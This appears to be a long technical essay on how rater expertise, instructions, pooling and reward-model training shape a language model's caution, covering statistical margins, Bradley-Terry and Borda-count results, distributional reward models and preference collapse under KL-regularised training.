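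| | Instructions A | Instructions B | Effect of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Lay raters | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Effect of the raters | 10 points | 10 points | |

Switching from instructions B to instructions A raises the share by 25 points in either group. Replacing lay raters with experts raises it by 10 points under either set. This developer could therefore change the model's caution more by rewriting the instructions than by hiring different raters.

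Without all four cells, the developer could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Experts under A and lay raters under B differ by 35 points, which someone might attribute entirely to expertise. The figures are 45% for experts under B and 60% for lay raters under A, so comparing only those two cells would make the experts seem less cautious, when they are actually more cautious.

The effects won't always add up like this. If lay raters had chosen the cautious answer 55% of the time under B, the instructions would have changed their rate by 5 percentage points and the experts' by 25. The developer would then have to report a separate effect of the instructions for each group. This could happen if the instructions used a technical term that only experts understood.

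Within each group, the developer should randomly assign each person only one set of instructions, since someone who has learned one rule may keep applying it after switching to another set. The developer can't randomly assign expertise, so the 10-point effect of the raters could come from professional training or from any other difference between the groups, such as age or pay.

### How much 200 pairs can show

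These percentages are only as reliable as the number of judgments behind them. For a share p based on n independent judgments, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If each cell of the table contains one judgment on each of 200 pairs, every share has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points. The margin for a difference between two cells is larger because both shares are uncertain. Under instructions A alone, experts exceed lay raters by 10 points with a margin of about 9, so the true difference could be close to zero. Averaging the differences under A and B reduces the margin to about 7 points. The effect of the raters is probably between 3 and 17 points, and the effect of the instructions between 18 and 32.

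This calculation holds only if all 200 pairs are trade-off pairs. If the developer draws 200 pairs at random and only 20% are trade-off pairs, just 40 are useful, and the margin of error for the experts' 70% grows from 6 points to about 14. Finding or writing trade-off pairs is cheaper than collecting 1,000 ordinary pairs.

The number of raters matters as much as the number of pairs. Suppose five experts judge 40 pairs each, and an expert's rate of choosing the cautious answer typically differs from the average for all experts by 15 points. The margin is again about 14 points, because the result depends heavily on which five people the developer hired. Having the same five people judge more pairs would barely reduce the margin. Jafari and colleagues' panel of three psychiatrists has the same weakness.

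Testing many kinds of pair also raises the risk of a false positive. If the groups don't differ at all and the developer runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. The developer therefore needs to confirm any surprising result on new pairs.

### A mismatch hidden by pooling

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found a difference between groups that disappeared when the raters were pooled. The paper tests whether a language model can replace a human rater. The test takes three people's judgments of each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the agreement changes. It repeats this many times with randomly drawn items and raters to allow for sampling error.

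They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A model passes if the test shows with enough confidence that replacing a person with the model increases disagreement by less than 10%.

In DICES-350, one of their datasets, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The people's alpha was 0.20, so their disagreement was 0.80. To pass, a model could lower alpha by at most 0.08 when it replaced one of the people. Four of the eleven models passed when the researchers drew judgments from all 123 people.

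Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups, including that one. The Latinx raters made up 18% of the pool, so a mismatch with them had little effect on the pooled result.

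The mismatch may be small or even due to chance. The models only narrowly failed, and failing means there was too little evidence of a match, which doesn't prove a mismatch. Even a model with a 95% chance of passing each of the 13 tests would pass them all only about half the time if the results were independent. The three models' failures in the same group aren't fully independent evidence, because the test compared all three with the same 22 people. Omar and colleagues advise accounting for the number of tests before drawing conclusions about a particular group.

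Their simulations show more clearly how pooling favours the majority. The simulations used two groups of artificial raters with different views and a model that followed the smaller group. When the larger group dominated the pool, the model rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than the raters.

The test could also compare two groups of people, for example by replacing one expert's judgment with a lay rater's, but the experts would need to agree reasonably well among themselves. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that gave random labels could pass when alpha was below 0.1.

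### Finding the features that predict choices

So far, the developer has had to decide in advance which kinds of pair to examine. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds the relevant differences in the answers themselves.

The researchers first used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting answer B's numbers from answer A's describes how the two differ, but not in a form a person can read. So they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned to reconstruct these differences from 32 features. It could use only about four features per pair on average, which encouraged each feature to represent one recognisable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis.

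Next, the researchers had a language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and describe the difference. Another model used this description to judge 300 other pairs. If its judgments didn't match the feature's values significantly better than chance, the researchers discarded the feature.

Finally, they estimated how well each remaining feature predicted the raters' choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

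Here z is how much more of the feature A has than B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. Including ℓ prevents a feature from seeming popular just because it is common in long answers. β acts like the weights in the boiler example, and α allows for a general tendency to choose A.

Across seven datasets, the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a reward model did. In one dataset, raters had explained some of their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair. Only 33.3% matched when the researchers substituted randomly chosen inactive features.

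The method is less suited to testing whether a group rewards accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method could detect a preference for hedging or bullet points, but probably not that pharmacists had rejected an answer because it lacked a warning about cold remedies.

### What the datasets reward

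Movva and colleagues found that raters in most datasets preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but many other preferences varied widely. The table lists some features related to caveats and directness, with the average change in an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
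| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's circumstances | +1 point |

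HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public collection of comparisons, the Reddit data reflect users' votes on comments, and Community Alignment is a recent collection meant to cover diverse values. Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly disliked refusals. Movva and colleagues found that the refusal feature was strongest in comparisons where one answer correctly declined a toxic request and the other often complied. But HH-RLHF's raters preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests.

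A developer who combined these datasets would be training a model on conflicting choices. But the conflict doesn't prove that the raters have different values, because the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters. As Movva and colleagues put it in a formula,

$$P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{choice} \mid \text{answers}, \text{prompt})$$

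Only the last term describes how people choose. PRISM encouraged its participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The same person might want a neutral answer about abortion and a definite one about which bicycle tyre to buy.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, uses a language model to propose principles that might explain people's choices, then tests how often each principle predicts them. One principle, choosing the answer that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information", matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. It was relevant to 46.2% of PRISM's comparisons and 10.2% of Chatbot Arena's, so the two groups were probably responding to quite different conversations.

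Giving raters the same instructions doesn't solve this problem. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM took answers from 21 models, and those answers often differed in tone or in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers reflecting diverse values, so they differed more in content. Raters can't show whether they prefer engaging or declining if every answer they see engages.

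A value can also seem unpopular because it appears in answers where it is irrelevant. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. The raters may have cared about the environment but not wanted to hear about it in an answer on another subject.

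Comparing raters within one dataset removes some of these differences. Movva and colleagues estimated separate weights for individual raters in the Community Alignment dataset and found that raters' preferences varied most on whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points. Answers in paragraphs were 48 percentage points less likely to win overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred them. But the raters started their own conversations, so some of the variation could reflect what they asked about.

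The analysis by Findeis and colleagues of two groups of PRISM participants has a more serious problem. One group seemed to prefer concise answers and the other more detailed ones. But the researchers had selected 30 pairs of answers in which the first group chose the one by Mistral-7b, and 80 in which the second group rejected the one by Llama-2-7b. The apparent difference may therefore reflect how these two models write as much as what the two groups like.

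If both groups judge the same pairs, a developer can estimate the difference between their weights directly by adding one term to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \delta g z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here g is 1 for an expert and 0 for a lay rater, so the lay raters' weight on the feature is β and the experts' is β + δ. If δ is clearly different from zero, the groups respond differently to the feature or to something that tends to accompany it.

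### Changing the recorded choices

A model learns from whatever predicts the raters' choices, so a feature can influence the trained model even if it wasn't the reason for those choices. Movva and colleagues demonstrated this with refusals in Chatbot Arena. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained reward models on the original and altered data.

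The researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a public set of questions. The model trained on the original choices picked the right answer to 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they swapped 1,000 pairs, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Performance on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

The raters' opinions had stayed the same, but the researchers had decided that refusing was the right response to those requests and had overruled the raters who voted against it.

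## What a reward model learns from each group

Reversing those 1,000 votes changed the scores of answers to questions that no rater had judged. This can happen because a reward model fits a single rule to all its raters' choices, then uses that rule to score any answer to any prompt.

### From recorded choices to a general rule

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. They remove the part that predicts the next word and add a small layer that outputs one number. Inside the language model, each prompt and answer becomes a long list of numbers, ψ₁ to ψ_d, that reflects features such as topic, tone and layout. The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

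$$r = w_1\psi_1 + w_2\psi_2 + \dots + w_d\psi_d$$

Training adjusts these weights, and usually the language model underneath, to reduce the total penalty for wrong predictions across all the comparisons.

Suppose Group 1's raters usually choose answers that cite independent tests, whether the question is about boilers, cars or mattresses. Training then raises the weight the reward model gives to whatever those answers have in common. An answer about hearing aids that cites an independent test will also score higher, even if no rater saw a question about hearing aids. Group 2's choices would instead raise the weight on an early recommendation, including in answers about hearing aids.

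A reward model can apply a preference to cases where the raters wouldn't. If the comparisons include few medical questions, the model will probably score medical answers much as it scores other answers, even if the raters would want more caution in them.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) estimates how many points particular features add to a reward model's scores. It compares two versions of OpenAssistant's open-source reward model, only one of which was trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo recorded which of 19 features each text had. With the prompt and the other features held constant, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the version trained without HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 points in the version trained with it. Eloquence, which *SEAL* classes as an unintended influence, added 1.40 points without HH-RLHF and still added 0.81 with it.

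In 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs, the trained version gave the higher score to the answer the rater had rejected. Some of the raters' choices in these pairs were probably mistakes or close calls. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater on only 34% of the pairs where both versions contradicted the rater, compared with 86% of those where both versions agreed with the rater. But a general rule will also fail to predict the considered choices of raters whose priorities differ from most others', and the scores don't distinguish those choices from mistakes and close calls.

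### When length takes the credit

A reward model can predict a group's choices well and still learn the wrong reason for them. Suppose a group chooses the cautious answer 75% of the time, and in every pair the cautious answer is also 100 words longer. The reward model matches these choices if it scores the cautious answer 1.1 higher, but that difference could come from rewarding caution, length, or both.

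| Rule | Points for caution | Points per 100 extra words | Predicted choice of the cautious answer in training pairs | The same prediction when the cautious answer is 100 words shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only | 1.1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Length only | 0 | 1.1 | 75% | 25% |
| Half each | 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |

The three rules fit the training data equally well, so more comparisons of the same kind won't distinguish them. Developers often add a small penalty on large weights, which favours splitting the points evenly. In a large reward model, the result also depends on which feature the underlying language model already represents more clearly.

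In practice, the cautious answer will be shorter in a few pairs. Suppose this happens in 10% of pairs, and the raters, who care only about caution, choose the cautious answer 75% of the time. Always predicting the cautious answer would then be right for 75% of pairs, and always predicting the longer one would still be right for 70%. With enough data, training should favour the correct rule, but a developer who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss a reward model that relies mostly on length.

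If cautious answers tend to be longer, a difference in caution between two groups can look like a difference in how much they like long answers. For example, if physicians are more cautious than lay raters, the reward model trained on the physicians' choices may differ mainly in how highly it scores long answers. Developers can prevent this by including short cautious answers and long direct ones among the pairs. Adding length to the formula afterwards, as Movva and colleagues did, works only if the more cautious answer isn't always the longer one.

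### Pooling two groups' choices

Developers often combine comparisons from different groups without telling the reward model who made them. In the boiler example, Group 1 chose answer Y 75% of the time and Group 2 chose it 26% of the time, because they weighed caveats, sources and directness differently. If each group supplies half the comparisons, Y wins 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 26%, or 50.5%. When Y wins a share p of the comparisons, the best-fitting score difference is

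$$r(Y) - r(X) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Group 1's share of the comparisons | Y's share of the choices | Score difference in Y's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 55.4% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0.02 |
| 40% | 45.6% | −0.18 |
| 0% | 26% | −1.05 |

With an equal mix, the scores of X and Y are so close that an incidental feature such as layout can decide which is higher. If both groups slightly like bullet points and a bulleted list adds 0.1 points, putting X into bullet points is enough to make it score higher than Y, even though both groups had clear preferences about the boiler.

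Y scores higher when 60% of the comparisons come from Group 1, and X scores higher when 40% do. If 100 raters each judge the same number of pairs, replacing 20 Group 1 raters with Group 2 raters would reverse the first result. Choosing the mix of raters is therefore a decision about how the model should behave, even if the developer chose it because of cost.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied such a mix in steps of 10 percentage points in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They found that the trained models' opinions leaned further than the mix did on survey questions covered in training, and shifted less on other questions.

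These figures assume that both groups judge the same kinds of pairs. If physicians judge all the medical answers and lay raters judge everything else, the prompt indicates which group judged the pair. The reward model can then learn one rule for medicine and another for other subjects.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons made under two sets of instructions. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in one half of the dataset and the more harmless answer in the other. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

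| Training data | Harmful answer to a jailbreak scores higher | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model came close to the helpfulness model on ordinary prompts, but it preferred a quarter of the harmful answers. The two halves also contain different prompts, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference between the first two models.

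### A vote among three answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. They proved that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers:

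$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here n is the number of answers. The paper's own formula also counts each answer's tie with itself, which doesn't affect the order.

Suppose the boiler question has three answers. The first says "replace it", the second says "replace it unless it's under warranty", and the third lists things to consider without recommending anything. Sixty percent of raters like the direct answer best, then the qualified one, then the list. The other 40% like the qualified answer best, then the list, then the direct one.

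| Answer | Wins against direct | Wins against qualified | Wins against list | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Qualified | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| List | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The direct answer beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, but the qualified answer has the highest Borda count and so the highest fitted score. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose the qualified answer over the direct one, although 60% chose the direct one. The prediction is wrong because each answer has only one score, and the qualified answer's score also reflects its unanimous win over the list.

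If the developer had left out the list, the direct answer would have scored highest. Including an answer that comes last can therefore change which one comes first. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up using a voting rule in this way even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like the direct answer best claimed to prefer the list to the qualified answer, the qualified answer's count would fall from 70% to 40%, and the direct answer would come first with 60%.

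A comparison doesn't record how much a choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information makes an answer 10 points better for the 20% of users with low incomes and 1 point worse for everyone else. On average, it improves the answer by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points. But 80% of users choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores the answer with it 1.39 lower.

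Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. The order learned from comparisons does match the order of average values in some conditions, for example when the hidden differences between raters vary in the same way for every answer.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real raters see only a few answers to each prompt, so the result describes roughly how training combines their choices but doesn't predict the exact scores.

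### How reward models score divided pairs

Divided pairs are common in real collections. *Diverging Preferences* examined individual judgments from MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and from Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which contains helpfulness scores. It counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. It found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The MultiPref figure includes disagreements between two experts or two crowdworkers as well as those between an expert and a crowdworker.

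The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes: unclear requests, style, refusals and errors. These were the main ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
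| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each collection and checked how well they agreed on 50 more, so small differences between the percentages mean little. They attribute most of the disagreement to individual preferences, and more than 75% of it involves factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. However, they inferred the causes from the pairs, which is less direct than asking the raters. None of the categories specifically covers caveats or citations.

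They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on either the majority's choice for each pair or every rater's choice. The next table gives the average probability each model assigned to the answer it scored higher in new pairs. A value of 0.5 would mean the two answers had equal scores.

| Raters' judgments of the pair | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all choices | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all choices |
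|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverged, with strong preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

For MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices was about as decisive on pairs where raters were divided (0.798) as on pairs where they agreed (0.786). This is unsurprising, because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote produce the same majority label.

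Training on every choice made the model less certain about all pairs, not just those that divided people. It should have helped, since a vote of three to one then pulls the prediction towards 75% instead of 100%. But the probabilities fell to 0.663 for divided pairs and 0.669 for agreed ones, and the typical score difference shrank from about 1.3 to 0.7 for both.

The boiler calculation gave the best score difference for a pair whose votes were known. For a new pair, the reward model has to predict disagreement from the text alone, which these models mostly couldn't do. They were better at identifying ties, and the HelpSteer2 models' preferences were slightly weaker on divided pairs than on agreed ones.

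*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness. For 150 pairs of answers, three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. The researchers then changed the training so that the model had to score two answers further apart when ten judgments simulated by a language model were unanimous than when they were split. This raised the lower correlation to 0.63 and left the higher one almost unchanged. The gain is small, and both the human estimates and the simulated judgments are only substitutes for a real vote among users.

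AI judges can pick a winner about as often when raters disagree as when they agree. *Diverging Preferences* reports that a language model acting as a judge did so in 73.8% of the pairs that divided MultiPref's raters and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. It also scored answers to unclear requests, giving an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user for clarification. A developer who replaced raters with such a judge would be rewarding one way of handling unclear requests over another that many users might accept.

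### Giving an answer a range of scores

As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by bringing two scores closer together. A small difference could therefore mean that everyone finds the answers about equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer each one. Distributional reward models try to separate these cases by predicting a range of scores for each answer. In the most common version, the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

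$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, about 92% of raters should prefer A. If both are 2, only about 64% should. A appeals more on average in both cases, but the larger spread is a sign that people will disagree about it.

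*Diverging Preferences* trained such a model to predict how many raters would call A slightly better, significantly better or tied with B. It also trained a second kind of model, on HelpSteer2, to predict how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. The paper tested whether the models could find divided pairs using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that isn't divided. Guessing gives 0.5.

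On MultiPref, the AUROC for finding divided pairs was 0.458 for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority choices and 0.615 for the model with means and spreads. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.489 for the better Bradley-Terry model to 0.648 for the model that predicts scores from 1 to 5. Both gains are about 0.16. The model with means and spreads was as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models at its main task, predicting individual raters' choices. However, a model with an AUROC of 0.615 ranks a divided pair and an undivided one in the wrong order nearly 40% of the time.

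The spreads can also be hard to interpret because, as Fang and colleagues prove, comparisons alone can't determine them. If every mean and every standard deviation doubles, the fraction in the formula stays the same, and so do all the predicted choices. *Diverging Preferences* avoids this problem by fixing the units. Its model treats a difference of 0.5 points as the start of a slight preference and 1.5 as the start of a significant one.

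Fang and colleagues solve this by adding labels for whether each answer passes a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are −1 and 1 on the score scale, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. The mean of its score distribution must then be 1, because half the distribution lies above that point. The standard deviation must be 2, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean, which here is −1. The method predicted preferences better than the alternatives on four collections, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But the quality labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so the resulting spreads partly reflect those models.

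A developer can also use the ranges to check a whole collection for hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of the } \sigma^2}$$

An r² near 1 means that the text of the answers explains nearly all the variation in scores. The version that predicts a mean and a spread had an r² of 0.89 for HH-RLHF's helpfulness half, 0.77 for its harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. Doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't change r², so the scores' units don't affect it. A similar fall after combining experts' and lay raters' comparisons would suggest that the groups follow different rules, but it wouldn't show what those rules are.

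### Separating the raters from the training run

If a reward model trained on experts' choices scores answers differently from one trained on lay raters' choices, the raters may not be the reason. Two models trained on the same choices can also differ, because training involves random steps, such as setting the new layer's initial weights and shuffling the comparisons. A number called the seed determines the results of these steps.

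Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much these steps matter in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained a language model called T5 from scratch five times, then turned each copy into a reward model five times, using a different seed each time. This produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. When the task was to predict which answer raters found more helpful, the 25 mid-sized models did almost equally well, with an average accuracy of 68.5% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

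The models agreed much less when choosing the best of 16 new answers. Two reward models built from different copies of T5 chose different answers more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models had learned something in common, but they differed much more than their similar accuracy on ordinary comparisons suggested.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. Part of that variation may be harmless, because a Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Those differences are therefore a better basis for comparing reward models.

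Seeds seem to matter most when the answers are close in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where results in the Ties category varied by 0.072 across five seeds but by only 0.008 across five runs with the same seed. Trade-off pairs can also be close calls, so a developer should expect seeds to affect the pairs on which two groups are likely to differ.

To allow for this, the developer can train several reward models on each group's choices, using the same base model, settings and number of comparisons. This invented example has five models for each group, and the figures are the share of new trade-off pairs in which the cautious answer scored higher.

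| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' choices | 68% | 72% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Lay raters' choices | 58% | 63% | 61% | 55% | 63% | 60% |

The two groups' models differ by 10 points on average, with a margin of error of about 5, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference. If the developer had trained only one model per group, the difference could have been anywhere from 2 to 20 points, depending on the random seeds.

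Repeating the training with different seeds doesn't show what would have happened with other raters. If the experts' data came from five people, every run uses the same five people's data. The developer can test how much the result depends on each expert by leaving out one at a time and training again. Changing the seed also doesn't reveal an error that every run makes. If the cautious answers were always longer, all ten models might reward length. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models did not prevent mistakes they all shared.

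What a reward model learns also depends on its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The difference recurred and was hard to remove with more comparisons.

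Their tests used single words, so they don't show how much the base model affects a preference for caveats or good sources. But if a developer built the experts' reward model from Gemma and the lay raters' from Llama, the two could differ even if both groups had made the same choices. Using the same base model for both groups removes this problem, and repeating the comparison with a second base model would show whether the difference between the groups depends on the choice of base model.

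## How training turns a difference in scores into a difference in behaviour

A reward model's scores affect users only through the policy that the developer trains on them. Depending on a few settings, this training can turn a slight difference between two groups' scores into nearly opposite behaviour, or leave almost no difference in behaviour.

### What training aims for

The developer wants high-scoring answers but doesn't want the policy to drift so far that it writes badly. Training therefore looks for the policy that maximises

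$$\text{average of } r(y) \; - \; \beta \times \text{average of } \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the policy gave answer y before this stage, and π(y) is the probability afterwards. Both averages are over the new policy's answers to a prompt. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. β sets how heavily that movement counts against the policy.

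For the best policy, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. Rearranging this condition gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

So the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its score divided by β. For two answers, A and B, only the difference between the scores matters:

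$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

DPO has the same target.

### From 55% to 98%

Suppose a policy can give either a cautious or a direct answer. Group 1's raters choose the cautious one 55% of the time, and Group 2's raters choose it 45% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cautious answer scores ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, higher than the direct one for Group 1 and 0.20 lower for Group 2. The table gives the share of cautious answers after training for a policy that started with an even split and for one that started with 10% cautious answers.

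| β | Group 1, from 50% | Group 2, from 50% | Group 1, from 10% | Group 2, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 86% | 0.2% |

If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses and β is 1, each trained policy gives each response as often as its raters preferred it. Lowering β to 0.1 multiplies the score difference by ten, which raises the odds to the tenth power. Odds of 11 to 9 then become about 7.4 to 1. If one group prefers a response 55% of the time and the other 45%, their policies give it about 88% and 12% of the time, so a 10-point gap between the groups becomes a 76-point gap between the policies.

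A small β can narrow the gap between two groups' policies as well as widen it. In MultiPref, experts chose the longer answer about 65% of the time and non-experts about 68%. If both policies start out giving long and short answers equally often, a β of 1 keeps that 3-point gap. With a β of 0.1, both policies give the long answer more than 99% of the time, and the gap almost disappears. The effect of a small β depends mostly on whether the groups' preferences fall on opposite sides of 50%, even by a small margin.

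### Preference collapse

The starting policy matters as well as the scores. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a perfect reward model won't make a policy give each answer as often as raters prefer it, unless β is 1 and the policy starts evenly split between the answers. A policy that rarely gave cautious answers before training will still give too few of them afterwards, as in the first row of the table.

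Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy virtually ignores what a minority of raters prefer. In their analysis, this happens because the starting policy is lopsided. If it practically never gives a particular answer, multiplying that answer's probability by the exponential of an ordinary score leaves it close to zero. A small β can have a similar effect by exaggerating the differences between scores. It can also overcome a lopsided start, as when Group 1's share rises from 10% to 86%. Xiao and colleagues show that without any penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

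Researchers generated two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities that Llama-2-7B assigned to them. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's predictions were much less extreme. They suspect the cause is length, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words (or parts of words) and so shrinks as the text grows.

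That comparison probably overstates the problem for behaviour such as hedging. A cautious answer can be worded in thousands of ways, and users care whether they get a cautious answer at all. Even if half of the policy's answers are cautious, a particular cautious answer can be a million times less likely than a particular direct one.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best policy produces answers in the proportions implied by the reward model. Their first version made the small model OPT-1.3B write nearly meaningless text. A revised version applies the new term only to answers that are plausible under the starting model. By their own measure, it reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

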